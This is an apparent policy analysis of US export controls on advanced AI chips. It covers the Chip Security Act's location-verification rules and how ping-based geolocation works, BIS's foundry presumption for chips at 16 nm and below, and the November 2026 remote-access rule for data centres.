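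If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its report by 18 July 2027, propose a rule by 16 September and issue the final rule by 20 December. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks these periods are far too long given the speed of AI progress, but points out that Commerce could move faster than the bill requires.

Better technology could take much longer to become compulsory. Like the 2025 bills, the June amendment limits the first requirements to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Unless Commerce used its other export powers, it could not require a technique invented in 2027 until the later stage. It has two years to complete the study for that stage and up to two more to impose a requirement, so the technique might not be required until the end of 2030.

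### What would trigger a report

Under the May 2025 bills, a licence holder had to tell BIS promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. This gave companies little reason to look for such information, since an exporter that never contacted its customers after delivery would rarely obtain it.

The June amendment has a stricter trigger. A company would have to report when the security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. This would include a chip that stops responding, once the company has had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering would also trigger a report.

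The repair period matters because most chips that stop responding will do so for innocent reasons. For example, if 2 million covered chips abroad receive a check every week and 0.5% don't respond because of maintenance or network faults, 10,000 chips will miss a check each week. If 99% of them respond again within the repair period, BIS will receive 100 reports a week, which its staff might be able to read.

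But the new trigger may never take effect. In the 17 June version, the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement, but by 28 June the wording had changed to "may include". Commerce could then require location checks without requiring anyone to tell BIS when a chip fails one. BIS could still ask for the information, because the amendment allows it to keep a record of each chip's location and current user and to require companies to supply what it needs. Without automatic reports, though, BIS would have to know whom to ask and when.

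The amendment also dropped the duty to report that chips had reached the wrong user. If a data centre in Malaysia secretly sells its chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary next door, a location check will still correctly place them in Malaysia. The 2025 bills would have required a licence holder that learned of the sale to report it. The June amendment requires a report only when chips move to a destination of concern, although the sale itself may still break other export rules.

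### Who has to comply

The amendment requires "any covered integrated circuit product" exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country to have a security mechanism. It doesn't specify which company must provide, operate or pay for the mechanism. Commerce must instead ask for public comments on guidance about "the categories of persons subject to this requirement".

The text bars interpreting the mechanism requirements as applying to a company that fabricates a chip "unless the person also designs" it. TSMC would therefore be exempt when it makes chips for Nvidia. Intel would be exempt when it makes another company's AI chips but not when it makes its own. This exception suggests that Congress expected the requirements to apply to designers, since it would otherwise have little need for it. The exemption covers only the mechanism requirements, so BIS could still demand information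 from TSMC for its records.

The requirement is triggered by export rather than sale, so it also applies to designers that keep their chips. If Google shipped its own covered chips to its data centre in Malaysia, that would be an export even though nobody had bought them.

Now take a chip that Nvidia sells to a server maker in Taiwan. The server maker sells the finished machine to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. The requirement could apply at every border crossing, and again if the data centre sold the machine to a neighbour. BIS could assign the work in several ways:

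- If BIS makes the designer responsible for everything, Nvidia will need location data from a Malaysian company with which it may have no contract. It would probably have to write a right to the data into its sales terms and make each buyer pass it on.
- If BIS puts the duty on whoever exports or resells the chip, the Singapore distributor will be liable for a feature that it can neither build nor test. Large distributors could demand a guarantee from Nvidia. Small ones might have to accept whatever Nvidia offered.
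- BIS could also split the work, so that Nvidia supplies the firmware, the data centre keeps it running, and one named company sends the reports. The amendment allows this, since it lets Commerce vary the mechanisms "by geographical region and by party".

Splitting the work fits the companies' abilities best, for the same reasons that a separate standard for each company is better than a shared penalty. But companies can't plan for a split until they know BIS has chosen it. The deadlines for the proposed and final rules are only 95 days apart, and the final rule is due on the same day as the requirement itself. A distributor might discover in September that it is responsible for chips it has already agreed to deliver in January. To be safe, companies could specify in their contracts now who will install updates, who may see the location data and who pays for an audit.

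The Act is also unclear about chips that are already abroad. On a natural reading, the requirement applies to them only when someone next sells or moves them. Smugglers would not install a location feature before doing so, so the Act would do little about existing chips unless their owners voluntarily accepted a software update.

A company that thinks BIS has put it in the wrong category would have few legal remedies. The amendment treats breaches as violations of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, and applies section 1762 of that Act. Section 1762 exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual route for challenging a federal agency in court. The comment period on the proposed rule may therefore be a company's best chance to influence its duties.

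### What counts as a security mechanism

The 2025 bills defined a chip security mechanism very broadly, as any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or any physical one, but then required the chip to have one that verified its location. The June amendment keeps the broad definition and lists methods that Commerce can accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
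- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- "ping-based" location verification, in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

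Rehman notes that these are alternatives, so one may be enough. The audits also don't have to be unannounced. An operator that knows the date could move chips back for the inspection, and Rehman compares the audits unfavourably with nuclear inspections, which can take place at short notice. A scheduled audit would not have caught the smuggler with the shell company in Malaysia. "Periodic" audits can still be unpredictable, so Commerce could fix much of this in the rule by requiring random dates and serial number checks.

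Attestation suits a company such as Microsoft, which owns its data centres and can count its own machines. The amendment accepts attestation only from a company that keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. Nvidia could not truthfully attest to this for chips it has sold. If Commerce relies on attestations for the large American cloud companies, the duty on designers will mainly concern the chips that go to everyone else, which are also the most likely to disappear.

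Of the methods, location verification most clearly requires the designer's involvement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls it the toughest of the options.

The amendment also limits what the Act requires. It does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions. Its examples are a kill switch, which turns a chip off remotely, and geofencing, which restricts a chip outside an approved area. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" cybersecurity. Other clauses exclude consumer chips, central processors and chips inside the United States.

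These limits are weaker than they look. The bills introduced in May 2025 do not prohibit features that could degrade cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, although CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that does. The June text also falls short of a prohibition, providing that nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch. The Act does not remove any power Commerce already has to require one under another export law, and a separate clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. A foreign buyer who wants a guarantee against kill switches would need stronger wording, such as "the Secretary may not require".

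The limit on physical changes affects designers more immediately, because a location check would have to run as software or firmware on the hardware they already make. They wouldn't have to redesign a chip, which makes the one-year deadline more realistic, but the check would depend on how well the existing chip protects its secret keys.

### How a location check works

The method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. A check of the kind that TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* describes could work like this:

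1. A trusted server, which the amendment calls a "landmark", stands at a known address, for example in Singapore. It sends a random number to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The server stops the clock when the answer arrives. It checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
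4. The server halves the time, because the signal had to go there and back, and multiplies it by the speed of the signal.
5. It repeats the test several times and keeps the shortest result, since a busy network can add delay but can't remove it.
6. It draws a circle with that distance as the radius and compares it with a map.

If the shortest round trip takes 10 milliseconds:

10 ÷ 2 × 200 km = 1,000 km

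The chip must be within 1,000 km of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is more than 1,800 km away, so the chip isn't in China. A cautious regulator might assume 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light through air, in case someone uses a radio link instead of fibre. The radius then becomes 1,500 km, which still excludes China.

The true distance is usually much shorter than the result, because cables rarely run in a straight line and routers take time to pass on the data. Signing the number also takes the chip time, and each millisecond adds 100 km to the radius unless the server can safely subtract it. These delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is, so a short measured delay is good evidence that the chip is nearby.

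A long delay shows much less about a chip's location than a short one. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore through fibre. But a chip in Malaysia on a slow connection might also take 26 milliseconds, so the delay alone doesn't distinguish them. The server can repeat the test later, or a second server nearer to the chip's supposed address can run it too. Each server's result places the chip within a circle around that server, so the chip must be where the circles overlap.

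The number of servers needed depends on geography. One in Singapore could verify the location of most chips in Malaysia. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a server there would need a round trip of less than 2 milliseconds to show that a chip was on Taiwan's side of the strait. The server would have to be close to the data centre and have a good connection, and the chip would have to sign quickly.

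This precision is enough for the June amendment but not for the 2025 bills. A chip within 1,000 km of Singapore might be in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or southern Thailand. A location this rough still shows whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern, which is the test in the June amendment. The 2025 bills required a report if a chip was anywhere other than the location on its licence, and a location this rough could not show that someone had moved it from Kuala Lumpur to Jakarta.

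Even a perfect result proves only that a device with the chip's secret key was inside the circle at the time of the check. If an attacker could copy the key out of the chip, another device could answer in its place, so the result is only as reliable as the protection of the key. The result also doesn't identify who owns the chip or what it is computing. A Chinese company could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without changing the result. The June amendment asks Commerce to look for mechanisms that detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement it then imposes covers only diversion.

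A failed check doesn't prove smuggling. The owner may have switched the chip off, put it in storage or blocked outside connections for security. A government or bank that keeps its servers off the internet may be unable to use the method, so Commerce would have to accept an audit or attestation from it instead.

### Whether designers can build it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its members' engineers may have been less doubtful. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, the representatives never put this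 in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Other evidence supports Foster's 2025 statement that Nvidia had already built much of the necessary technology into its chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, reports that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that working prototypes exist for the H100. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are.

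It is therefore hard to argue that designers can't build a location check. It is less certain that one would work reliably on a very large number of chips, in many countries and behind different companies' security systems. The trade associations want proof "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. The June amendment partly avoids the problem, because Commerce could start with chips going to high-risk countries and use audits elsewhere until it knew how often the checks failed.

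### The security objection

The argument about location checks became an international dispute on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips.

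Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in control that the owner has no say over is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will try to exploit. His main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held copies of the keys to read messages, but researchers found flaws in the design and the project failed. Reber also rejected the comparison with services that find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

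The warning about kill switches had some basis in the bill as it then stood. The House bill ordered Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips and to require any it found appropriate, though the bill itself did not require a kill switch. Foster originally wanted to go further, telling Reuters in May 2025 that regulators should also write rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up.

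The June amendment addresses most of this part of the objection. It drops the requirement to study ways to modify diverted chips and makes clear that the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch. Commerce may still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, so a kill switch remains possible.

Reber's broader point about security still applies to location checks, but less strongly. Every chip would need extra code that responds to an outside server, and attackers could look for flaws in it. But a program that only signs a random number doesn't need access to the customer's data or the power to stop the chip. If the designer properly isolates it from the rest of the firmware, a successful attack might produce a false location without giving the attacker control. Security will depend more on how well designers do this than on anything in the statute. Audits and attestations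 avoid this risk because they add no code to the chip.

BIS's own records may be a more tempting target. A spy who obtained a database of the location and user of each covered chip abroad could learn which companies and governments were building large data centres. The amendment requires Commerce to seek comments on how companies should share the information securely. It also requires Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity, but only when developing the enhanced mechanisms of the later stage. A cautious rule would apply the same priority from the start and collect no more detail than BIS needs. BIS could often enforce a ban on diversion to China with only each chip's country and the result of its last check.

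### Whether foreign buyers would trust the chips

Reber's distinction between a feature that an owner chooses and one that someone else imposes is harder to answer. A data centre in Malaysia could not lawfully buy the chip without the mechanism. Even if the code were harmless, the buyer would have to accept it under a US law on which it had no vote. As its one concession, the amendment requires the proposed rule to explain how it would work in countries whose laws protect privacy or require data to stay within their borders, and to allow flexibility where those laws make it necessary.

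China is a special case because the mechanism is meant to detect chips that have gone there illegally, so no change in the wording is likely to satisfy Beijing. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's opposition in July, when senators moved to add the Act and two related measures to the defence bill. The lost sales may be limited. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, but the company has told investors not to expect any revenue from China.

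Buyers in other countries matter more to the argument. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the Act to a 1998 law he voted for. That law put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then built supply chains without American parts and advertised their satellites as "ITAR-free", after the name of the US arms regulations. He fears customers will avoid American AI chips in the same way.

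The comparison has some value, since both laws attach conditions to a product that the buyer keeps. But the 1998 law moved a whole class of civilian goods into the arms regime, while the Chip Security Act would add a check to chips that are already subject to export controls. The check might also make some of those controls less burdensome. The June amendment requires Commerce to report any recommendations for more flexible rules on where chips with security mechanisms may go. A buyer in Malaysia might welcome a location check if it meant a faster licence. For now, a faster licence is only a possible recommendation, and the buyer would have to accept the check either way.

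Townhall also cites Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. US controls had already restricted what Nvidia could sell there, and Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, so the figures are poor evidence of how customers elsewhere would react to a location check. A better test would be whether buyers in South-East Asia and the Gulf start choosing Huawei after the requirement takes effect, and whether they give the check as a reason.

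The amendment provides for this outcome. Commerce must compare foreign chips with American ones every year. It may waive any part of the Act if it finds that the mechanisms have become an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that its other export powers have not dealt with the volume of foreign chips outside the Act. It must then give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions make it difficult for Nvidia to obtain a waiver merely by predicting lost sales. They also mean Commerce could probably act only after foreign chips had gained a substantial share of the market, and by then some customers would have built their data centres around them.

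## Writing a duty for foundries and packaging companies

The Chip Security Act would exempt a foundry that only makes chips that other companies design. But export rules that BIS issued on 16 January 2025 already require foundries and packaging companies to treat any logic chip made on an advanced process as a controlled AI chip until a credible party shows otherwise.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

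A foundry builds the layout that its customer sends, so a customer that lies about a design can make the foundry an unwitting supplier. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation.

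From October 2023, BIS treated an order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign that a foundry had to investigate before shipping. BIS (2025) later concluded that this warning sign missed too much, since some chips with fewer transistors were powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order dies with 45 billion transistors each and have a packaging company combine two of them into a product with 90 billion. And some contracts stopped the foundry from analysing the design file.

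### How the presumption works

The rule starts from the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows. It covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. These include a great many phone and car chips. When a foundry or packager wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the most strictly controlled class of AI chip, and was designed for data centres. The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, so a phone maker doesn't have to rebut it again when it ships a phone.

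The foundry or packager can rebut the presumption in three ways:

- **By who designed the chip.** The designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- **By the foundry's own packaging.** The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
- **By an approved packager.** A packaging company on BIS's list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

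The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028, and a foundry would want BIS to supply one before then.

Approved designers have passed a US government review. The first list named 33 of them, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Infineon. The first list of approved packagers named 24. An approved designer attests to the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. If the chip is an AI chip by those figures, the usual licence rules apply, so Nvidia's place on the list doesn't exempt the H100.

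An authorized designer has not been through that review. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country that BIS lists in group A:1 or A:5 (mostly US allies and members of export-control agreements), and it must not have a parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. It must also agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

The foundry reports every quarter on the covered chips it sells to authorized designers, with the product names and quantities. It attaches a vetting form on each designer, which includes these questions:

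- Does the company lack a website, or use an email address without its own domain name?
- Do public records contradict its account of its business, for example by showing a handful of employees at a supposedly large firm?
- Do its senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a blacklisted company?

A foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" before it goes ahead. BIS put the reporting on foundries because only a few can make these chips, while they work with far more designers and packagers. It expected the rule's new reports and applications to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes each, which seems very little time to trace a designer's owners.

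### A harmless chip and the three tests

Take an invented chip that processes images from a car's cameras. It has an area of 100 square millimetres, on a process that fits 120 million transistors into each:

100 × 120 million = 12 billion transistors

The chip performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 800 and a performance density of 8. That density is above the export rules' threshold of 5.92, but the threshold applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so the chip isn't an AI chip under 3A090.a.

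If Infineon designed the chip, Infineon attests to those two figures and TSMC can ship it. A small Munich designer that BIS has never reviewed can qualify as authorized by giving TSMC the information for the report.

TSMC could instead package the chip in Taiwan and attest that it has 12 billion transistors, well below 30 billion. Or it could send the wafers to ASE, an approved packager, which would make the same attestation. Neither option depended on the designer's nationality under the January 2025 rule, so a start-up in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai could use them too.

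If the designer puts three of these dies in one package without high-bandwidth memory, the total is 36 billion transistors, which is too many in 2026 and 2027 but acceptable from 2029. Until then, the designer would have to be approved or authorized, even though the three dies together reach a TPP of only 2,400 and the product goes into a car.

### Why use a presumption

Under BIS's presumption, a foundry has to treat a chip as controlled if nobody produces evidence to the contrary. The burden of proof falls on companies that can measure a die and count the dies in a package, and a lie on the datasheet does not help a customer that lacks approved or authorized status. If BIS had simply banned foundries from making AI chips for barred customers, it would have had to prove in each case that the foundry knew, or had reason to know, what the chip could do, and the foundry could have pointed to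 the customer's datasheet.

The exceptions to the licence requirement keep the burden tolerable. Requiring a licence for every chip at 16 nanometres and below would have made companies apply to BIS even for ordinary phone processors. With the exceptions, BIS expected the rule to add only 375 licence applications a year. It also noted that designers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries bring in the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and most of these designers could continue without a licence.

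A presumption of this kind works only if the fact that rebuts it is a good guide to the fact that matters. Transistor count is a fairly good guide to performance, because a chip needs more transistors to do more arithmetic at once, but it isn't exact. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, or roughly 198 for each billion. At that ratio:

30 × 198 = 5,940 TPP

A chip just under the limit could therefore exceed the 4,800 at which strict controls begin. Rebutting the presumption would not exempt a foundry that knew the real figure from any licence the rules require. But a designer trying to evade the controls would aim for 29 billion transistors, and the foundry would have no figure to check the designer's claim against.

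Authorized designers are the weaker part of the scheme because a smuggler can register a company in an allied country. BIS argued that companies in those countries are less likely to misstate what their chips can do, which is probably true on average. But the foundry is again relying largely on the designer's word, supported by a form and by corporate records that a careful front company would keep in order.

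BIS meant this status to be temporary. Under the January 2025 text, a designer would have had to apply for approval to stay authorized after 13 April 2026, and its status would have lapsed 180 days after it applied. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. A company that applies on that day would stay authorized until 29 June 2027. If BIS hasn't decided by then, the Munich designer will have to rely on a packaging attestation.

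### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association sent its objections on 14 March 2025, and the most practical one concerns timing (SIA 2025). A foundry that relies on an approved packager needs that packager's attestation before it ships the wafers. No finished package exists at that point, so the packager can attest only to what it plans to make. The association asked BIS to drop the attestation requirement when the wafers are going to an approved packager. That would be reasonable, because the packager faces the same presumption when it exports the finished chip and can count the dies by then.

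The association also wanted an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for AI training. At the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 1,980, high enough to be covered by the test for small, dense chips. Four dies with 9 billion transistors each, all under the limit, could also be combined into a package with 36 billion. The association's fallback is safer because it would exempt such chips only if they have neither high-bandwidth memory nor an equivalent, such as a direct connection between dies.

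SIA's request about prototypes is easier to accept. Several customers often share a "multi-project wafer" to test their designs, and each typically receives a few hundred dies. If BIS wanted a limit, SIA proposed 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. Even 600 dies as powerful as the H100 would be far too few to train a frontier model. Ten wafers is a much looser limit, because a 300-millimetre wafer holds around 600 dies the size of the camera chip. SIA also asked BIS to exempt chips that a foundry makes only to test its own process and gets back after packaging.

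Chips also contain "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only keep the surface even during manufacture. The association wanted BIS to exclude them from the count. This would make the count more accurate, but the foundry would need the layout file to know how many there were. Multiplying area by density gives a cruder estimate, but the customer can't lower it by labelling transistors as dummies.

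The last major request was that approval of a US parent should cover its wholly owned subsidiaries anywhere. Failing that, the parent should be able to attest for a packaging site in an embargoed country such as China. BIS had refused approved status to companies based in those countries because they could face pressure to give foundries false information. A US owner only reduces that risk, because the staff who count the dies would still work in China.

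### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule, better known for limiting remote access, made the presumption much harder for some designers to rebut. According to National Law Review (2026), the transistor attestations no longer help if the designer or its ultimate parent is in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five newly restricted countries, which include Malaysia and Singapore. BIS said it made the change to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories in third countries.

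For the camera chip, with its 12 billion transistors, the change looks like this:

| Designer | Ways to rebut, January 2025 | Ways to rebut, since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon (approved) | Its own attestation, or packaging | The same |
| Small company in Munich | Authorized status, or packaging | The same; to be authorized after 31 December it must have applied for approval |
| Start-up in Kuala Lumpur | Packaging | None until BIS approves it |
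| Company in Shanghai | Packaging | None; BIS does not accept Chinese companies as approved or authorized |

The rule also expanded where the presumption leads to a licence requirement. Classing a chip as 3A090.a matters only where 3A090.a chips need a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to require one everywhere, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce that rule. Foundries and packagers now need a licence for any destination if the chip is in this class and its designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers headquartered in Israel cannot be authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

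TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the company will halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, which leaves Chinese designers mostly with the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also paused shipments to designers outside China while it checked their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed the pause. Nikkei's source said the rule affected processors for smartphones and self-driving cars and would hit many start-ups in Asia.

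The presumption about 16-nanometre chips had been in force for almost two years, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* presents it as new. Until November, a foundry could rebut it for almost any small chip by counting transistors. For the affected designers, BIS has replaced that physical test with a judgement about the company. The new test is harder to cheat, because a Chinese buyer's front company in Singapore now has to pass a government review. But it gives up much of what made the 2025 rule attractive, because the Kuala Lumpur start-up has to wait for officials in Washington even if TSMC can measure its die and know that it is harmless. BIS could soften this by restoring the attestation for very small packages without high-bandwidth memory, and it is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

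### What a foundry can and cannot verify

A foundry can verify the physical facts about its dies, and about the finished package if it does the packaging, but it cannot know where the chip will be in a year or what it will compute. TSMC could have measured every Sophgo die correctly and still not have known who received them. The 2025 rule also would not have caught the smuggler with the Malaysian shell company, because nothing about those chips was misrepresented when they left the factory.

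The quarterly reports give BIS little help with such cases. They could show that an unknown designer has suddenly ordered a million dies, which would be a good reason to look at its customers. But they leave out approved designers, so they don't cover the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia, the ones smugglers most want.

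## Writing duties for exporters, data centres and their customers

TSMC can't know who will use a chip after it leaves the factory, but the company that sells the server and the data centre that runs it can often find out. The remote access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November 2026 gives duties to both, and it took effect three days later. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales.

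Under the rule, BIS relies on its power to refuse a licence and on know-your-customer checks, in which sellers and data centres ask who their customers are, who owns them and what they want the chips for. The rule requires no new chip feature, since a location check can't detect renting.

### From recommended checks to a licence requirement

In January 2009 BIS advised that its rules did not cover rented computing power. It reaffirmed this advice in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. But the text did not expressly cover chips whose computing power a Chinese company would only rent, as National Law Review points out.

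In May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS went a little further by publishing a list of warning signs and recommended checks for chip sellers. It also advised them to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. In an accompanying policy statement, BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

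This was much softer than the present rule. A seller did not break the law just by skipping a recommended check, and a Chinese retailer with no military connection appeared free to rent any number of chips. The size marker was also higher, at 10 megawatts. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of other equipment, so a site that size could run about 7,000 of them, whereas the new rule can apply once restricted companies have access to 758.

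BIS tightened its position twice before November. In January 2026 it made customer checks a condition of licences to sell certain chips to China, requiring the Chinese recipient to screen for unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). In June it confirmed that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so it remained in place after the decision not to enforce that rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that the June guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using their chips if they were otherwise complying with the export rules.

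### What an exporter must find out

Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a covered chip or server is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data centre can be in any foreign country. The same requirement applies to a distributor that re-exports the chips from Singapore or resells them within Japan.

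BIS reviews these applications case by case. But it applies a presumption of denial to most direct sales to restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company may therefore still find it easier to rent a cluster than to buy one.

As worded, the licence requirement depends on what the data centre provides as a whole, not on who will use the chips being shipped. Once a site is above the threshold, a seller that knows this needs a licence for any further covered chips it sends there, even if they are for another customer, such as a local hospital.

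The November rule adds a way for an exporter to show that it lacks "knowledge" of a prohibited use, which again includes awareness that one is highly probable. BIS expects the exporter to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and to be able to produce it. The checks must cover whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS treats this as a warning sign and presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the problem before the sale.

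This presumption reverses the incentive that the Prodigy case created, because a data centre that doesn't look into its customers will have trouble buying chips. It has less reason to look into them once it has bought all the chips it needs, since the exporter makes its checks at each sale.

It is less clear how much ownership makes a customer restricted. Suppose a Chinese investor holds 15% of a Singapore start-up. The check should reveal the stake, but the licence requirement depends on where the start-up and its ultimate parent are headquartered. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, concludes that having Chinese founders, employees or minority shareholders does not by itself determine whether a company is restricted. But Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be defining "ultimate parent" broadly, to include control as well as ownership. If the investor's 15% carried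 most of the votes, a careful exporter would treat the start-up as restricted.

The exporter also has to consider who its customers are working for. If a French company rents chips in Frankfurt to train a model for a Chinese bank, BIS counts this as access "for" the bank. Its explanation also covers a customer that provides AI models to a restricted company. Read literally, this could include a French developer with one ordinary subscriber in Shanghai, and it is unclear how many of the developer's chips would then count towards the 12 million. BIS should say whether it means only models made for a particular client or any model on general sale.

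### The warning that travels with the chips

If an exporter sells covered chips without a licence, it must give the recipient a warning. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists the contents:

- BIS must give permission before anyone uses the chips at a data centre to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies.
- Whoever makes that change, such as the data centre operator, must obtain the permission.
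- The recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

The exporter must keep a record of the warning. If the recipient resells the chips without a licence, it must warn the next buyer. The warning costs little and makes it hard for an operator in Jakarta to claim later that it had never heard of the rule. But it gives the exporter and BIS no information about what happens to the chips afterwards.

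### What the data centre must do

The operator's duties continue after delivery. An operator that bought chips without a licence and rented them to local companies for two years may need a licence to rent them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of customer as a transfer within the country, even though the chips stay in the same racks and have the same owner.

This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale note that the rule has no exception for data centres that American companies run. Microsoft would therefore need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies from its data centres in Japan.

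The new data centre control doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported and the legal definition of an in-country transfer covers only foreign countries. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the control, while renting 800 in Osaka would require a licence. Other rules could still apply in Texas, including sanctions and restrictions on military uses.

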